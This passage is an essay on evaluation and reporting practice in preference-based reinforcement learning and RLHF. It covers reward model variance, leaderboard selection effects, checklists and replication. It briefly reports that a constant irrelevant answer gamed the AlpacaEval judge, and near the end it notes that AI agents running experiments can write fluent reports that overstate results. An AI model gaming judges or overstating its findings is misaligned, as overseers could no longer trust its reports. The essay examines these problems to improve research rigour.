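Suppose that a language model writes poor, fair and good answers equally often and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models score these answers as follows:

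| | Gibberish | Poor | Fair | Good | Pairs ranked correctly | Variance over likely answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 0 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 6 of 6 | 0.0003 |
| Reward model B | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 5 of 6 | 0.087 |

The weight of the good answer initially grows at a rate of $\frac{1}{3}(1.00 - 0.98) = 0.007$ with A and $\frac{1}{3}(1.00 - 0.60) = 0.133$ with B, so learning starts 20 times as fast with B, the less accurate reward model. Putting both on the same scale would not remove this difference, because both already run from 0 to 1. Most of A's range goes to penalising gibberish that the language model hardly ever writes.

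Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to $\text{variance}^{-1/3}$, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. The variance depends on which answers the language model tends to write, so the best reward model for one language model can be a poor choice for another. This might explain why Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models worked badly with Tülu. In best-of-N sampling, by contrast, only the reward model's ranking of the answers matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

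To test the theory, they trained a 2.8B language model and treated an existing reward model's scores as the true reward. One of the six reward models they tested ranked every pair correctly, but its scores fell in a narrow range. Training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with reward models that correctly ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the language model's own answers. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of a reward model's scores and −0.28 with its accuracy on those pairs. A measure that combined variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. These correlations are rough because they come from only six reward models, one of which was built to demonstrate the effect.

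Accuracy mattered more as training continued. With the less accurate reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a further experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance was too inaccurate to produce the best training results.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves a related limit for attempts to remove a bias from a reward model. It constructs cases in which the correction helps some starting language models and harms others. The reward functions are identical across these cases, so no accuracy benchmark on a fixed set of answers can tell them apart.

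### Judges and leaderboards for trained models

Testing the trained language model avoids this problem, but the tests have weaknesses too. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for a program that gave the same irrelevant answer to every prompt, while the best verified language model had 57.5%. This was a deliberate attack, so it doesn't show that ordinary win rates are wrong, but a high win rate alone is weak evidence of quality. Online DPO's lead over offline DPO is more credible because it also appeared on maths problems that a program checked.

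Selection can also occur on leaderboards based on human votes. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare anonymous answers from two models, and the organisers turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which also submits models.

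In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputes the size of the effect. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues' simulation gives a much larger gain, but they report it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

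Most of the disagreement comes from how much the versions are assumed to vary. The best of 50 equally good versions will score about 2.25 standard deviations above their average, so a gain of 11 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5, which is plausible for voting noise alone. A gain of 100 points from 10 versions corresponds to a standard deviation of about 65, so voters would have to like some versions much more than others. Most of that gain would then be real, at least with these voters, and would remain if new votes were collected.

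Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. The organisers point out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But four other models ranked between the two copies, so a difference of a few places on the leaderboard can mean little.

LMArena argues that any provider may test privately and that finding the best version is useful. It promised to mark some ratings as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in. The software developer Simon Willison objected that LMArena's first replies had not addressed the main complaint, that companies can hide their weaker results.

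Training on data from the Arena can also raise scores on related tests. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from 0% to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that the result doesn't apply to the leaderboard, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge. The result is still relevant to preference-training papers that compare the ArenaHard scores of methods trained on different data.

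## What papers should report

Readers could spot most of the problems described so far if papers reported a few more numbers and included a few simple controls. The table lists ten such items.

| What to report | Failure it would catch | Papers that need it |
|---|---|---|
| The smallest gain that the runs can reliably detect, from a power calculation | Gains too small for the experiment, such as REED's 0.06 on Cheetah-run | All |
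| The score of every run, in a public file | Misprinted tables, hidden failures and selection of the best runs | All |
| A confidence interval for the difference between methods | Claims that two methods match because the gap is not significant | All |
| An equal number of settings tried for each method, and the rule for choosing among them | Leads that come from tuning, such as SimPLe's over Rainbow | All |
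| The labels used in each run and in tuning | Label counts that omit most of the human effort | All |
| A baseline with random queries from the same pool | Selection rules that do no better than chance | Those that choose queries |
| An agent trained on a constant reward | Benchmarks on which the reward hardly matters | Those with offline data or episodes that can end early |
| A search for test data in the training data | Scores inflated by contamination | Those on language models |
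| New agents trained on the finished reward | Rewards that work only for the agent trained alongside them | Those that claim to have learned a good reward |
| Results with human labels | Gains that depend on a simulated labeller | Those that claim to save human effort |

The first eight items are a minimum, and much of the work is record-keeping. A team that can do only five runs per method can still publish, but it should state that its experiment could reliably detect only gains of about 1.8 standard deviations or more. A team that claims its method beats all earlier ones needs enough runs to detect the lead it reports. If it claims that 50 labels work as well as 500, it also has to decide beforehand how large a difference counts as negligible.

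The last two items depend on what a paper claims. For example, the abstract of the PBRR paper describes human preference data as costly and PBRR as needing "substantially fewer preferences", but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues drew their experimental labels from a Bradley-Terry model. Such labels are enough to show that the method works in simulation, but a claim about saving people's time needs at least a small test with people.

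The public file should list each run's method, task, seed, number of labels, final return and average return over training. Readers could then compare PEBBLE's scores across papers that use different measures. The file should also include failed runs. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) warns against dropping or repeating a run whose parameters diverged, because poor settings may have caused the divergence. Promising to share the data later is not enough. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 1,792 papers in open-access journals whose authors had offered to share their data on request, and 93% of them did not share it.

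### One comparison, filled in

Suppose a team gives PEBBLE a new rule for selecting the most informative pairs from the agent's recent behaviour, and calls the new method X. The team claims X beats PEBBLE on Quadruped-walk with 500 labels. The numbers below are invented. Scores are normalised returns, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Power | 36 runs per method, enough to detect a gain of 0.10 in 80% of experiments if the standard deviation is 0.15, as in 20 pilot runs |
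| All runs | Public file with every run of each method and of the reference agent |
| Difference | X 0.70 (0.16), PEBBLE 0.58 (0.15); gain of 0.12, 95% interval 0.05 to 0.19 |
| Tuning | 20 settings per method, one run each, chosen by true return |
| Labels | 500 per run, plus 10,000 to tune each method |
| Random queries | Random pairs from the same recent behaviour 0.66 (0.15); X leads by 0.04, interval −0.03 to 0.11 |
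| Constant reward | 0.04 (0.02), five runs |
| Contamination | Not applicable, since no network had earlier training |
| New agents on the finished rewards | X 0.55 (0.20), PEBBLE 0.50 (0.21); gain of 0.05, interval −0.05 to 0.15 |
| Human labels | 10 runs per method, 10,000 labels in all; other people preferred X's agent in 54 of 100 comparisons |

Two-thirds of the gain also appears in the random baseline, where the program picks pairs at random from recent behaviour, and the rest could be due to chance. A reader who saw only the third row would probably conclude that the new measure of information works. The team can claim that X beats PEBBLE in simulation, but not that the new measure is the reason, that X learns a better reward function, or that it has an advantage with human labellers.

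The label count matters too. At five seconds per label, 500 labels take about 42 minutes, but a user who has to repeat the tuning needs 10,500 labels, which take nearly 15 hours. This total excludes labels for the other 35 runs because a user needs only one trained agent. A real user also couldn't tune by true return.

Some entries would differ for a language model. DPO has no separate reward to replace with a constant, but a team could train on the same pairs with the labels shuffled. For ORPO, this would show how much of the gain comes from imitating the answers and how much from the preferences. Instead of training a new agent on the finished reward, a team could use its reward model to train a language model from another family.

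### What existing guidance leaves out

The recommendations of Agarwal and colleagues, which come with a software library named rliable, cover the statistics well. Besides the interquartile mean (IQM) and bootstrap intervals, they include two summaries that would suit PbRL. A performance profile shows, for every possible score, the share of runs that exceed it. If a reward model misdirects one run in five, the curve drops to 80% at a very low score, so readers can see failures that the IQM hides. The optimality gap is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target:

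$$\text{optimality gap} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \max(1 - x_i,\ 0)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_K$ are the normalised scores of all $K$ runs. A normalised return of 1 is a natural target in PbRL.

Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests, which turn a matter of degree into a yes or no. A power calculation is still useful for planning, because it also predicts the width of the confidence interval. If a team plans its runs to detect a gain of 0.10 with 80% power, the 95% interval will extend about 0.07 on either side of the estimate.

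Patterson and colleagues give the most practical advice on tuning and ablations. For instance, they point out that comparing a tuned agent with a version missing one component is unfair unless the researchers tune that version too. They also re-tested SAC, the algorithm that PEBBLE uses, against DDPG on HalfCheetah, with 30 runs instead of the original paper's five. SAC reached its published average only after they added 10,000 steps of random exploration, which was in the original code but not in the paper. When neither algorithm had the exploration phase, DDPG with better settings was competitive with SAC and probably better.

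Both guides are written for settings where the environment supplies the reward, so they don't cover the number of labels, the labeller, or the difference between a good agent and a good reward function.

Conference checklists are broader but less demanding. The NeurIPS checklist covers error bars, training details and computing resources. According to a copy of its guidelines, *paper information checklist*, authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, such as that error bars would take too much computation. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, for a conference on language processing, is closer to what PbRL needs. It includes the exact number of training runs, the range of values for each setting and the method of choosing among them. A team could answer all of these questions without reporting the labels it used for tuning.

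The REFORMS checklist has 32 items, including ones on tuning, suitable baselines, uncertainty, and overlap between training and test data. Kapoor and colleagues designed it for scientists who use machine learning to study something else, such as children's life outcomes. They did not intend it for the typical NeurIPS paper, although they think some items could be useful for such papers. REFORMS has no equivalent of the constant-reward control or the random-query baseline.

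### Whether checklists change practice

NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility checklist in 2019. Kapoor and colleagues report that the share of papers with code and data rose from about half in 2018 to over 75% after the change. We can't attribute the whole increase to the checklist, because NeurIPS also introduced a code-sharing policy and a replication challenge that year.

Ticking a box on a reproducibility checklist doesn't guarantee that authors did what they said. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, found that about 40% of authors reported including code with their first submission, and reviewers confirmed it for 71.5% of those papers. Reviewers noted in 5,298 reviews that code was available, but had looked at it in 2,255 and found it useful in 1,315.

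In language processing, *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) analysed the checklist answers for 10,405 submissions. Reporting seems to have improved when the checklist was introduced and then levelled off. Papers with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted. Better papers may have more to report, but the pattern gives authors a reason to answer "yes" when in doubt.

The most recent audit, *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026), is less encouraging. It examined 73,922 answers from the EMNLP 2025 conference. In the main track, 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" were empty or had at most ten words. A short explanation can be adequate, so contradictions are clearer evidence of carelessness. In 15.5% of main-track checklists, authors answered "no" to a general question and "yes" to a question that depended on it, for example by saying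 they had used no datasets or software and then saying they had documented them. (The paper's abstract gives this figure as 6%.) Answers about experiments had better explanations than answers about ethics.

Checklists therefore seem to encourage easy changes, such as sharing code, but these studies don't show that checklists lead researchers to do more runs or tune more fairly. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) adds that someone who made up results could fill in a checklist as easily as anyone else. The AI assistant that NeurIPS tried in 2024 could only check whether a paper claimed to report error bars.

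Questions that require a number would probably work better than yes-or-no questions. Researchers can quickly answer "yes" to "Did you report error bars?", but they have no similarly easy answer to "How many labels did you use for tuning?" If the runs were in a public file, a program could also recalculate every average in the paper and catch many copying errors before publication.

### Why weak reporting persists

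Computing time is part of the reason. Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 1,000 GPU-days for five runs on each of over 50 Atari games. But many of the standard tasks in preference-based RL need much less computation, so this can't be the whole explanation there. It also doesn't explain why papers leave out numbers that the researchers already have.

Researchers also have more to gain from many small experiments than from a few reliable ones. Suppose a team can do 360 runs, and none of its ideas improves on the baseline. With 36 runs per method it can test five ideas, and the chance that at least one shows a significant gain is $1 - 0.975^5 = 12\%$. With five runs per method it can test 36 ideas, and the chance rises to $1 - 0.975^{36} = 60\%$. So even if nobody cheats, a team that publishes only its successes will have something to publish far more often if its experiments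 are small.

Reviewers can make this worse by expecting every new method to rank first. Agarwal and colleagues observe that more rigour usually leads to more modest claims, so careful authors may be at a disadvantage unless conferences require the same care from everyone. Pineau and colleagues note that publishing a positive finding takes much less evidence than overturning one.

Replications have also earned little credit, and NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* acknowledges that the field's emphasis on novelty doesn't easily reward them. NeurIPS 2026 has the conference's first official track for replications, including failed ones. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the track as an experiment. Papers must first pass review at the journal TMLR, so replications don't have to compete with new methods for a place in the main programme.

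NeurIPS also has a category for negative results, but its reviewing guidelines require the result to matter to many people and contradict a common belief. A careful study showing that one PEBBLE extension makes no difference would probably not qualify, although a replication of the original paper could fit the new track. PbRL needs many such studies, because most of its claims are about modest improvements to one baseline.

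### The case against more rules

Stricter requirements would make it harder for small laboratories to publish, and could encourage authors to work on their statistics instead of their experiments. Jordan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that even a reliable ranking, which few researchers have the resources to produce, doesn't explain why a method works. In their survey of NeurIPS 2022 papers, only 35% of those with experiments included one designed to explain how an algorithm works.

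They give an example that needs little computing. In a small grid world with four rooms, they tested whether exploration methods improve an agent's decisions everywhere or only in the places it usually visits. Starting the agent in rarely visited places improved its decisions across a larger part of the grid, which is useful to know when designing a new method. They would still use benchmarks, but mainly to check that an idea also works outside such small experiments.

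Their estimate that trustworthy intervals need more than 100 runs per task comes from a harder problem than most PbRL papers face. They corrected the intervals for 112 combinations of algorithm and task, and this correction depends on extreme results that small samples rarely contain. A comparison of two methods on one task needs far fewer runs.

Their main argument supports much of the proposed standard. The constant-reward control, the random-query baseline and the new agent trained on a finished reward all test why a method works. These tests can also need few runs, because failures are often large. Three runs were enough to expose the misleading reward of Tien and colleagues' reaching robot. If a small laboratory has to choose, readers would usually learn more from these controls than from another five runs of the main comparison.

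### Cheaper ways to get the same evidence

Testing on fewer tasks would leave more runs for each one. Whether this helps depends on the claim. If $M$ tasks have similar variation between runs and a team does $n$ runs of each method on every task, the average gain over all tasks has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{nM}}$$

Only the total $nM$ matters, so 36 runs on one task give the same precision as nine runs on each of four. Jordan and colleagues likewise found that adding tasks reduced the uncertainty in overall scores, and Patterson and colleagues suggest treating a group of related tasks as one large task. It is therefore better to spread runs across tasks for a claim about average performance, and to concentrate them for a claim about one task or about how often a method fails. Many papers instead spread a few runs over several tasks and then draw conclusions about each task.

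Matching the random choices of the two methods can also help. Patterson and colleagues recommend giving both methods the same initial weights and starting positions. If the paired results have correlation $\rho$, the number of runs falls to

$$n \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{\Delta^2}$$

A correlation of 0.5 between the results of paired runs would halve the number of runs needed. The correlation may be close to zero in PbRL, where small differences early in training quickly grow, but a team can measure it in a pilot study without extra runs. Each pair still needs a new seed, because results from one fixed seed may not hold for others.

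Sharing baseline results would reduce the number of training runs each team needs. *Open RL Benchmark* (2024) offers recorded training runs of reinforcement learning algorithms so that researchers don't have to repeat the experiments. If 36 well-tuned PEBBLE runs were available, a team could test a new extension with half as many new runs. Patterson and colleagues advise reusing results only if the implementation is trustworthy and the new method is a simple change to the same code. SURF, RUNE and REED all extend PEBBLE, so studies like these could often reuse its results.

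Success rates discard a lot of information that other measures can keep. Two agents that both succeed count as equal, even if one took ten times as long. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) tested alternatives on benchmarks for AI agents, including some classic reinforcement learning tasks. One alternative ranks an agent that completes the task above one that doesn't. If both complete it, the faster one ranks higher. If neither does, the ranking depends on the highest level of progress that one agent reached before the other.

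Success rates left about 75% of comparisons tied, while measures like this one left about 35%. Such measures could help with PbRL's robot-arm tasks, where papers often report only success rates. But they can't replace more training runs, and faster isn't always better, for example when a robot is feeding someone with a spoon.

### Reruns by AI agents

AI agents that write code and run experiments could make replication much easier. For small simulated tasks, the main obstacle is probably the time it takes to get another team's code to work, rather than the computing, which agents don't reduce. The NeurIPS replication track welcomes studies that use or evaluate automated replication.

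Earlier replications by people suggest that missing details could hold such agents back. Pineau and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tried to reproduce 255 papers and succeeded with 63.5%. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they didn't reply. Authors who expected their results to hold up may have been more willing to help, but missing details probably explain some of the gap. An agent working only from public material would face the same problem, so complete reporting becomes more valuable as reruns get cheaper.

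Teams would also need to check the agents' conclusions, because a fluent write-up can overstate a result. They could let agents do the runs but have a fixed program calculate the results from the complete file.

Making experiments easier to run could also produce more false successes. If an agent can test hundreds of variants overnight, some will beat the baseline by luck, as in the example with 36 ideas. Papers that use agents should report how many variants the agents tried and repeat the winning comparison with new seeds before claiming a gain.
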